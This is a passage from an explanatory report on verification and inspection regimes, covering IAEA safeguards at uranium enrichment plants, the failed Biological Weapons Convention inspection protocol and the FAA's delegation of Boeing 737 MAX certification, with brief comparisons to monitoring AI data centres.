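Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hold a radiation detector against a pipe to check whether the gas inside is below 20 percent enrichment. The operator need not reveal the exact figure, because the check is what *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards* describes as a "go/no-go" test. Operators rarely let inspectors take gas samples in the centrifuge hall, although the IAEA's criteria provide for it. Inspectors do not open the centrifuges, and Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need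 to examine rotors or bearings.

Two hours is short enough for inspectors to catch an operator who has re-piped a cascade, since undoing the work would take much longer. It is less effective against a secret cylinder, which staff might disconnect and move before the inspectors reach it. The Hexapartite project did not deal with secret feed. Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States pointed out that the IAEA was visiting plants 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect low-enriched uranium made from secret feed.

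They proposed that operators record every cylinder's movements in a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer, before they know whether an inspector is coming. Inspectors would then arrive at random and compare the entries with the cylinders in front of them, while cameras caught anyone removing a cylinder after the announcement. In one of their examples, the operator of a 1,000-tonne plant has concealed a fifth of its capacity and needs 19 days to make 75 kilograms of undeclared uranium-235. It could do this at any time in the 351 days outside the annual inventory. The chance that at least one of 13 random visits falls in those 19 days is

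1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³ ≈ 0.51

This just meets the IAEA's goal of a 50 percent chance of detection for low-enriched uranium. Under the proposal, more frequent inspections would also let the operator release cylinders sooner. With 6 random visits a year, it would have to hold cylinders for 32 days so that inspectors had enough to choose from, but with 18 visits it could release them after 11 days.

### Instruments that reveal only what is needed

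Inspectors can use instruments to monitor a plant between visits, if the instruments do not reveal how the centrifuges work. The online enrichment monitor sits on a pipe that carries gas to or from a whole unit. A detector measures the density of uranium-235 in the pipe, while pressure and temperature sensors give the density of the gas as a whole. The monitor calculates the enrichment from these readings, without any information about the speed or shape of the rotors. The large plant in Goldston and colleagues' scenarios would have 24 monitors, on the feed, product and tails pipes of each unit.

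Load cells are scales that weigh cylinders while they are connected to the plant's feed, product and tails stations. As a feed cylinder empties, the product and tails cylinders should together gain the weight it loses. If an extra cylinder at one of these stations feeds the process, the weight lost and the weight gained no longer match. *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, by Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues, explains how inspectors can use continuous weighing to judge whether a plant is running as declared.

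A detailed record of the weights could also show a competitor how well the centrifuges perform. Inspectors at Georges Besse II, a very large French plant run by Orano, therefore receive the load-cell data only once every ten minutes (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021, *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*).

Goldston and colleagues suggest going much further. Each instrument would send two bits, perhaps every six hours, to report whether it was working and whether a human needed to check the plant. Some proposals for monitoring AI data centres rely on a similar idea. The drawback is that the IAEA would learn very little from an alarm about what had happened, so inspectors would have to go and look. If false alarms were common, both operators and inspectors would soon lose patience.

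Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating work. A metal seal over a cylinder's valve shows whether anyone has opened the cylinder since inspectors last measured its contents. Operators or governments usually ban cameras from the centrifuge halls, but inspectors often set them up at the feed and withdrawal stations during the annual inventory. Goldston and colleagues propose putting cameras in the halls with software that would report a change in the pipes without releasing the picture.

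Architects can avoid some of these problems. The IAEA's *International safeguards in the design of enrichment plants* (2019) recommends fixed inspection routes that keep secret equipment out of sight but leave the important pipes visible, with curtains or covers only where the route is not enough. Durst and colleagues add that pipes should be colour-coded and that inspectors should be able to walk the hall from end to end. They advise against basements or concealed spaces next to the hall, which would look suspicious even if they were empty. The designer of a new plant can also put a panel like the one that staff at Marlow, the invented chemical company, had to cover after the inspectors arrived in a place inspectors never need to go. Doing this at the design stage is far cheaper than rebuilding the plant later.

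### Can inspectors trust the operator's equipment?

Many of the measurements come from equipment the operator owns. In 2008, when the inspectorates and the operator began working out how to share data from Georges Besse II, they considered splitting the raw signal from the load cells to give inspectors their own copy. They decided this was unrealistic, so the data pass through Orano's controllers first. A one-way connection protects the plant from malicious code on the inspectors' computers, but not the inspectors from false data. Goldston and colleagues warn that detection in their scenarios depends crucially on load cells, which the IAEA does not fully control.

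Inspectors can check an operator's scale by putting a known weight on it, which they keep under seal so that nobody can alter it. They also bring portable scales, but these are much less accurate than the operator's. Durst and colleagues give an error of 1 to 5 percent for portable scales and about 0.01 percent for the operator's best scales. On a 10-tonne load, the portable scale could be off by at least 100 kilograms and the operator's by about 1 kilogram. Inspectors can catch crude fraud with a portable scale, but to catch anything subtler, the IAEA needs the operator's scale and a good way to test it.

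The inspectors' software at Georges Besse II checks for contradictions by comparing readings from the load cells with those from the separate scales that weigh each cylinder on its way in and out. It also calculates the enrichment from the flows of material. Anyone cheating would have to falsify several sets of records consistently, which is difficult but possible for someone who controls all the instruments, so the inspectors still make unannounced visits. They check which feed stations are occupied, take samples from the pipes outside the halls or wherever the arrangements allow, and compare the results with the data. Vial and colleagues consider these visits essential for showing that the data collected while the inspectors are away are genuine.

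The arrangement has benefited both sides. The IAEA began using it in November 2020 and cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 percent. It can now check the weight and enrichment of every product and tails cylinder, whereas inspectors at enrichment plants usually aim to verify at least 20 percent of the flow. Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for a monthly inspection. People at the inspectorates and a French government body involved in the project reported these results after only a few months of use. The IAEA's reduction in inspection days depends partly on Euratom, which did not reduce its own visits and looks after the computer system.

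The instruments are of little use if the operator tells the IAEA that a unit is closed for maintenance, because a lack of flow is then normal and staff could start re-piping. Goldston and colleagues suggest detectors for hydrogen fluoride, which forms when someone opens a pipe and the uranium gas meets moist air. They also want flow meters under IAEA seal, so that inspectors would rely less on the load cells. Until such devices are in place, how far the IAEA can trust shared equipment depends on the visits that test it, because without those visits it would mostly be checking the operator's data against other data from the same operator.

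### Operators as trainers

Inspectors need to know what a normal enrichment plant looks like, and few people outside the industry can teach them. The IAEA therefore depends on the governments and companies it inspects for training as well as data. British support between April 2021 and March 2024 was worth more than £5 million, according to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*. This support included laboratory analysis, experts provided at no cost to the IAEA, and training that the agency could not provide from its own resources. Another 23 support programmes offer similar help. In December 2025, six IAEA inspectors took a course in Brazil with six colleagues from ABACC, the joint Brazilian and Argentine inspectorate. Part of the course took place at Brazil's commercial enrichment plant, whose operator helped run it.

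Urenco is setting up a permanent training and testing centre for this work at Capenhurst in north-west England, with the IAEA and the British, Dutch, German and American governments as partners. It held a launch in August 2024, and its *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024) gave 2025 as the date for full operation. The centre occupies a decommissioned centrifuge plant, as Nuclear News' *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* (2024) reports. Inspectors can practise there among real pipes, and engineers can test new instruments without interrupting production.

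Urenco owns the centre, so a company under inspection will help shape what inspectors think is normal. This is a mild form of the shared outlook that can lead to regulatory capture. The risk is probably smaller here than at most regulators, because much of an inspector's work is checking whether quantities match, and a friendly relationship does not change the result. Inspectors who train on Urenco's equipment may also be slower to spot something odd in a plant of a different design.

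### Secret plants and governments that refuse

None of these methods works at a plant the inspectors do not know about. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. Tempus, in *Progress in safeguards*, reported that in 1983 the agency had found no anomaly that would indicate that a significant quantity of safeguarded material had been diverted. The finding did not cover material outside safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre they had visited regularly.

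The discoveries in Iraq and events in South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. The IAEA approved the standard text in 1997. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear work, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit more places. The British version, IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2021), normally requires inspectors to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a location on a site where they are already working. As in chemical plants, the host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets. Here it can also do so to protect information that could help others build weapons. The host may not use these limits to stop the IAEA from resolving a question about the host's declaration.

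A state has to agree to the protocol, and it can stop cooperating later. Iran accepted extra monitoring under a 2015 deal with six world powers, and in January 2016 the IAEA announced that it would use its new enrichment monitor there. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had cameras and enrichment monitors removed. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months. Before the attacks, that stock included about 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

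Countries with nuclear weapons have even more freedom, since they choose which plants to offer for inspection. In 2026 the British government asked Urenco to support its military enrichment programme. The Treaty of Almelo, which set up the company's joint arrangements, would probably keep the Capenhurst plant on the list of sites under safeguards. But the United Kingdom could legally withdraw any military material made there, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The panel sees Urenco's ownership as the more serious obstacle, because the German and Dutch partners are unlikely to approve.

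## Why drug makers resisted inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Diplomats spent most of the 1990s trying to create one, but the United States rejected their draft in July 2001. Chemical companies had helped write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied for the treaty, whereas American drug makers fought much of a similar plan a few years later.

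### Ten years of preparation

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, points out that the equipment used to grow microbes for weapons also makes vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so chemical inspectors can check whether large amounts of material are missing. Microbes multiply, so a small plant could make a militarily useful quantity within weeks and would not need to keep a stockpile. Even finding a weapons agent may not prove a violation, because a company that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin first has to produce a large amount of the toxin, which it inactivates only late in the process.

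From 1987 the treaty's members exchanged information about their laboratories, but the reports were patchy and some never arrived. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was feasible. A conference considered the experts' report in September 1994 and set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would bind only the states that ratified it. More than 50 countries took part in the talks in Geneva from January 1995. By September 1997 their draft ran to 253 pages, and diplomats were adding square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, as fast as they added text. In 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered his own compromise text.

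Tóth's text had three main measures. Every year, states would declare the sites most relevant to germ weapons, such as biodefence laboratories, some production plants and laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes. Inspectors would make non-challenge visits, which involve no accusation, to some declared sites picked at random and to others where a declaration was puzzling and needed clearing up. Finally, a state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a particular site or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

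The random visits would have been short and rare. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three British academics who supported the protocol, give the limits in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* as two days and four inspectors per visit, and seven visits a year to any one country. They assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide and that inspectors would visit 3.6 percent of them, or 90 sites, each year. At that rate, the average site would have received a visit about every 28 years.

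### The drug makers' objections

In May 1996 the executive committee of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represented the largest American drug companies, endorsed the aims of the treaty. PhRMA also published a paper on how it wanted inspections to work. It would accept investigations of alleged violations but no other visits. Each investigation would need the approval of three quarters of the protocol's executive council, and the company would make the final decision about what was secret. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett 1998) identifies PhRMA's main worries as trade secrets, reputation and expensive new regulations.

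A drug company's most valuable secret may be a living microbe. Tucker values the DNA sequences in one engineered microbe, which produces human insulin, at more than $1 billion. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, includes a summary of a 1999 law in which Congress accepted that a single strain can represent much of a company's investment. An inspector who left with a few living cells could in principle grow more, whereas someone who glimpsed a catalyst in a chemical plant would still have to work out how to make it. AI companies have a similar worry about model weights, since anyone who copies the file has the finished product.

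A visit could also hurt a company even if nothing was stolen. Woollett, who worked for PhRMA, told Tucker that an unfounded allegation could seriously damage a firm's reputation. PhRMA also feared that hostile governments would request visits to harass American companies, perhaps in revenge for an investigation of their own plants.

A poorly handled visit in 1994 had already made the drug industry warier of international inspections. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia had agreed to visit each other's biological sites, because the Western governments suspected that the Soviet weapons programme had not ended. Russian officials kept the Western visitors out of suspicious areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, and the State Department coordinated the visit badly. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the arrangement. The episode is weak evidence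 about how visits under the protocol would have gone, since negotiators had not yet written any rules for them, but companies had no better evidence.

American officials then did little to regain the industry's support. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted fewer inspections than the National Security Council, which advises the president, and for three years the two sides could not agree. In January 1998 three cabinet secretaries settled on a compromise that ruled out random visits but accepted visits to clarify declarations. Tucker reports that nobody had consulted PhRMA about it, and he warned that the industry's hostility could keep the Senate from approving the protocol.

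When American negotiators proposed rules for these clarification visits that July, PhRMA and two other trade associations wrote to the government in protest. The trade journalist Lisa Seachrist reported that they called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection", because it would bring a company the same bad press as a challenge inspection without requiring evidence against it. Some proposals would have made companies declare their exact number of fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. An industry source said that no company could guarantee this figure on any given day. If a small error could trigger a visit, companies would have reason to declare as little as possible.

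This was a good objection, but it was as much a reason to improve the forms, for example with tick-box ranges like the chemical treaty's, as to make fewer visits. The industry also argued that scheduled visits would be useless because a violator could clean its equipment before inspectors arrived.

### What the industry and its critics agreed on

In August 2000 Klotz and colleagues published a joint position. Some of them, including managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, belonged to a PhRMA committee. The others belonged to a working group of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for a strong protocol. Both groups supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, and wanted managed access to apply whenever inspectors were on site.

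The joint paper proposed that American law should let a site's managers, rather than the government, decide how to manage inspectors' access, within constitutional and national security limits. Managers know which information is confidential, what they can safely show, and how else they might answer an inspector's question. The paper also proposed that companies help prepare their own declarations, approve them before the government sent them off, and have a chance to comment on nominated inspectors.

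A manager who knows best what needs protecting is also best placed to hide something from inspectors. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft protocol required a government to answer inspectors' questions in some other way if they were not given full access. Under the joint proposal, however, the government might owe inspectors an explanation that it could not order the manager to give.

The scientists considered non-challenge visits essential, but the companies thought the visits' value did not justify the risk to their trade secrets and reputations.

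### The votes needed for an investigation

PhRMA's proposal that three quarters of the council must vote for an investigation was a version of what negotiators called a green light. The alternative was a red light, under which an investigation goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Suppose the council has 40 members and the threshold is three quarters, or 30 votes. Then 11 members can block an investigation under a green light by withholding their support, or guarantee one under a red light by not voting to stop it.

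If each member had a 70 percent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the request would win a simple majority more than 99 percent of the time but reach 30 votes only about 31 percent of the time. Governments do not vote independently, however, because they consider their allies and trading partners. If a suspect had 11 reliable allies on the council, they could block the request however good the evidence was.

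PhRMA wanted each inspection to require approval by a 75 percent majority, because this would force the accuser to show probable cause, which the industry assumed nobody could ever do against a legitimate plant. The Clinton administration preferred to require approval by a simple majority. A compromise was possible, because negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty had faced the same choice between 51 and 75 percent and settled on 60.

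Governments avoid requesting challenge inspections even under the chemical treaty, where an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it (a "red light"). Requiring a three-quarters vote to approve each inspection (a "green light") would have added another obstacle. The dispute over non-challenge visits therefore mattered a great deal, because if PhRMA had won both arguments, inspectors would have had declarations to read but almost no sites to visit.

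### The American refusal

The negotiators met again on 23 July 2001, and within two days over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the text, even with changes.

Mahley argued that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, so no list of them could be complete. Pearson and colleagues replied that the text covered only the most relevant ones. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 together. Pearson and colleagues added that American negotiators had themselves pushed to reduce the number of biodefence and production sites on the list. Their reply deals with the complaint about paperwork, but a government that wanted to cheat could still use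 one of the many sites it did not have to declare.

The critics are more convincing about secrecy. By the end of 2000, governments as different as Switzerland and Iran had run practice visits at vaccine plants, drug factories and biodefence laboratories and submitted 11 papers about them. Pearson and colleagues conclude from these papers that visits under the protocol would pose minimal risk to confidential information. Mahley himself told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had not forced the United States to sacrifice sensitive information, and that he was confident of protecting biological sites equally well.

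Pearson and colleagues also compare the maximum of seven random visits a year with the 22,000 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration carried out. The visits would have taken up little of the industry's time. The comparison is less reassuring about espionage, because the agency's inspectors are American officials, while an international team might include someone from a competitor's home country.

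Mahley also doubted that random visits would catch anyone. Pearson and colleagues reply that the visits were meant to build confidence in declarations rather than catch violators, though a violator could never be sure of going unnoticed. This reply concedes a good deal to the drug makers, who had always said such visits were unlikely to uncover a weapons programme. Mahley's critics argue more convincingly that without the protocol, governments would have to rely on incomplete voluntary reports, press stories and intelligence estimates, with no right to visit anything.

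### Did the drug industry kill the protocol?

Drug makers helped to weaken the proposed inspection protocol. Their demands, especially over managed access, made inspections look less likely to find anything, which added to doubts in Washington about whether the protocol was worth having.

US officials, however, had many reasons of their own to oppose the protocol. The State Department believed that it would fail to catch violators, and the Commerce Department worried about American business. The Pentagon and the CIA were doing secret biodefence research that inspections might have exposed. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, and its negotiators wanted full declarations only from the bigger biodefence sites. Mahley then complained that such exclusions would let other countries hide weapons work, but Pearson and colleagues point out that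 the Americans had created this problem themselves.

The managed access rules are unlikely to have been decisive, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly identical ones and the US Senate approved it. Most European governments, Britain's in particular, wanted random visits despite having big drug companies, so a large drug industry did not always turn a government against visits.

Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to the American government. Companies routinely lobby against regulation, and officials are supposed to weigh those companies' interests against national security. Officials mishandled the Pfizer visit and left the industry out of their planning for years. If the drug makers had supported the protocol, it might still have failed, but the Pentagon and the CIA would have been less able to use the industry's opposition to shield their own objections.

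### The trial inspections of 2004

In the 1999 law, Congress had also told the government to test what inspections could achieve. Five years later, the government had still not done so, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS had brought together 14 experts from the American drug and biotechnology industries to design trial inspections. Two of them had inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq, and a third had represented chemical companies during the trials for the chemical treaty. The group was openly sceptical of the claim that the germ weapons ban could not be verified, because the United States had never properly tested that claim.

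Companies willing to host a trial would first get a detailed briefing. The inspectors would prepare using public information about the plant, then spend five days there. They would start with a tour, look through the collection of microbe strains and take a sample of the final product.

After the tour, the inspectors would examine the company's records, which the experts considered the core of the inspection. The company could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty, but the inspectors would ask for many overlapping records, so a false entry in one might contradict another. They would also interview managers and production staff and check the answers against the documents, looking for anything that made no scientific or financial sense. UN inspectors had used similar methods in Iraq in the 1990s and found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported growth medium.

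Sampling was the weaker part of the plan. The experts thought samples were the best way, apart from documents, to find a "smoking gun", but the only automatic sample would be of the finished product. This limit probably protects the valuable production strain, but a company that also made weapons would be unlikely to put them in the products it sells. The experts wanted to use the trials to work out rules for taking other samples.

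Their inspections would still have lasted more than twice as long as the random visits PhRMA had opposed. The 14 experts could not commit any company to taking part, but they knew the industry's secrets well and believed inspectors could work around them. But in 2004, nobody was trying to revive the negotiations.

### Still no inspectorate

The treaty's members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The mandate quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and allows for legally binding measures. The group decides by consensus, so a single member can block its report. The group first met in March 2023 and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the meetings show that it missed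 that date and had to reconvene in 2026.

When the ninth session of the BWC Working Group closed in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the wording on legally binding verification (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Members also disagree about how far a state may restrict exports of biological materials and technology, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists among the most contested issues.

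Even if every delegation accepts the report, it would create another working group on verification, not an inspectorate. In August, delegates were still negotiating what that group could discuss. Meanwhile the technology keeps changing, and the chairman opened the August session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

As of early December 2026, no international body verifies compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The working group is due to meet for its tenth session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. These are the last five working days in its mandate. A review conference in 2027 would then decide what to do with its recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference,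 was optimistic in August that the group would reach agreement, but warned that if it did not, "the whole process risks imploding".

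## Aircraft safety checks delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long had more power over American aircraft makers than any treaty body has over a chemical plant. It can ground an aircraft, fine its manufacturer and send its own inspectors into the factory. Yet Boeing's employees do much of the safety checking of a new Boeing aircraft on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called delegation. If the chemical weapons inspectorate delegated in the same way, Marlow's own chemists would inspect building 5 and send the results to The Hague.

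### Who appoints and pays the checkers

An aircraft model needs a type certificate, which approves its design. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate work on both.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for manufacturers, but each had a contact at the FAA who oversaw the work. In 2005 the FAA set up a new programme, phased in over four years, that authorised whole companies instead. An experienced company could choose for itself who acted for the FAA.

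The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how delegation worked at Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 delegates, officially called "authorized representatives", but they acted for the FAA when they approved a test or a safety analysis. Their questions for the FAA's experts usually went through Boeing managers and advisers. This spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but it left worried delegates with no easy way to reach the regulator.

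The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees in 2019. Only 24 were engineers, so there were more than 60 delegates per engineer.

The FAA makes the final decision on the type certificate and is responsible for determining whether the design meets its safety standards. It is supposed to reserve new or safety-critical features for its own engineers and delegate only familiar, low-risk work. It can remove a delegate, but rarely does. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the FAA's first concerns about an engineer and its refusal to renew his appointment.

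The division of work can change during a project. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. An international team of regulators later found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for safety documents about the software involved in both crashes, then delegated it.

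### The case for delegation

Boeing's engineers know their aircraft far better than a visiting official can, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But that estimate was for ending delegation across the whole industry, the most expensive alternative. At the same cost of $180,000 per employee, doubling the FAA's 45-person Boeing office would have cost about $8 million.

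Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. The FAA reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. This is weak evidence that delegation made flying safer, because the record also reflects better engines, cockpit warning systems and pilot training, though delegation clearly did not prevent the improvement. The House committee thought the good record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. In January 2020, however, a panel appointed by the transportation secretary judged the certification system effective.

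### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation's protected reporting of mistakes is a more convincing example of cooperation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

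In 1976 the FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines later added their own programmes, in which the company, the pilots' union and the FAA review reports together.

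A joint team of industry and government experts has used such data since the late 1990s to choose safety improvements. The team says its work helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 percent in about ten years. Nobody can say how much of that came from the reports themselves, but the exchange makes sense for both sides. The FAA gives up a minor penalty and learns about mistakes it would almost certainly never have discovered. Pilots get protection and can reach the authorities without going through their employer. Boeing's delegates had much less protection and much less independent access to the authorities.

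### How Boeing described the new software

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.

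Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 planes on order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A delegate agreed. In 2020 a Boeing lawyer wrote to the committee that the employees had merely decided to keep the name. He did not mention their decision to describe the software differently to outsiders.

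Boeing already had evidence that the software could be dangerous. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in November 2012, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegates knew about it, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

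In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, at low speed. Within hours of its managers approving the change, the company asked the FAA to let it take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Some FAA test pilots knew, because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

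Three months later, MCAS repeatedly counteracted a pilot's inputs on a test flight. A delegate asked what would happen if it kept activating, or if a sensor gave a false reading. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Nobody passed the delegate's concerns to the FAA.

In 2017 another delegate accepted a plan to wait until 2020 to fix an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing kept delivering planes with the fault and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash. FAA safety rules did not require the alert, but every plane should have had a working one because it was part of the approved design.

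### Two crashes in five months

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and the plane landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

A different crew flew the plane the next day without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

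### Four problems called capture

The committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. In this case the term covers four different problems, and fixing one may do nothing about the others.

The FAA lacked expertise. According to the international review, the FAA's Boeing office had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, and some were new engineers with limited experience. An FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Delegation probably makes the lack of expertise worse over time, because engineers who stop doing detailed work get less practice at judging it. But more experts would not have been enough. Some FAA staff knew about the MCAS redesign and did not tell the right colleagues, and in other cases the FAA's experts saw a danger but lost the argument.

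One of those disputes concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. Fragments from an exploding engine could cut it. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but senior managers overruled them. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, described a similar case on the Boeing 787. An FAA engineer had wanted a steel container around the plane's lithium batteries, but managers left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who approved the batteries without one. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required the steel container.

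An internal FAA survey suggests that many employees were concerned about outside pressure and delegation. The survey went to all 7,147 people in the FAA's safety organisation between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 (25 percent) replied. In the department that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the safety organisation, 43 percent of respondents thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, though 69 percent of respondents said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

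Most of this pressure seems to have come from industry through the FAA's own managers. Politicians had a more general influence. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in the certification process, and the FAA responded partly by expanding delegation. The committee's main findings include no case of a politician demanding quick approval of the MAX. The rudder cable and the batteries played no part in the two crashes.

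Some delegates also felt pressure from Boeing. In a company survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the committee, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

The FAA had already seen signs of this by 2015, when it settled a series of enforcement cases against Boeing after finding that some employees who were supposed to represent the regulator were representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits in the years when most of the violations occurred exceeded $80 billion. Boeing could easily afford these penalties, but Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depends on penalties that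 a company will notice.

The surveys show that pressure was common, but not that it silenced the delegates who knew about MCAS. Some raised concerns inside Boeing, which suggests they were not too frightened to speak. They may have thought the matter closed once their colleagues had explained the concerns away, especially as they had no duty to tell the FAA.

The evidence is strongest for concealment by Boeing. The company planned how to describe MCAS to outsiders, did not share the simulator result and delivered planes with an alert it knew was broken. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. Boeing could legally withhold some of the other information, because the rules did not require it to share everything it knew.

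Of the four problems, concealment probably contributed most to the crashes, and delegation made it easier. The FAA's engineers might well have spotted the danger if they had kept the MCAS review and known the system's details. Stigler's theory that industries acquire their regulators fits the rudder cable case better than it fits MCAS, because a company that fully controlled its regulator would have had little reason to hide anything from it.

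### Repairs since 2020

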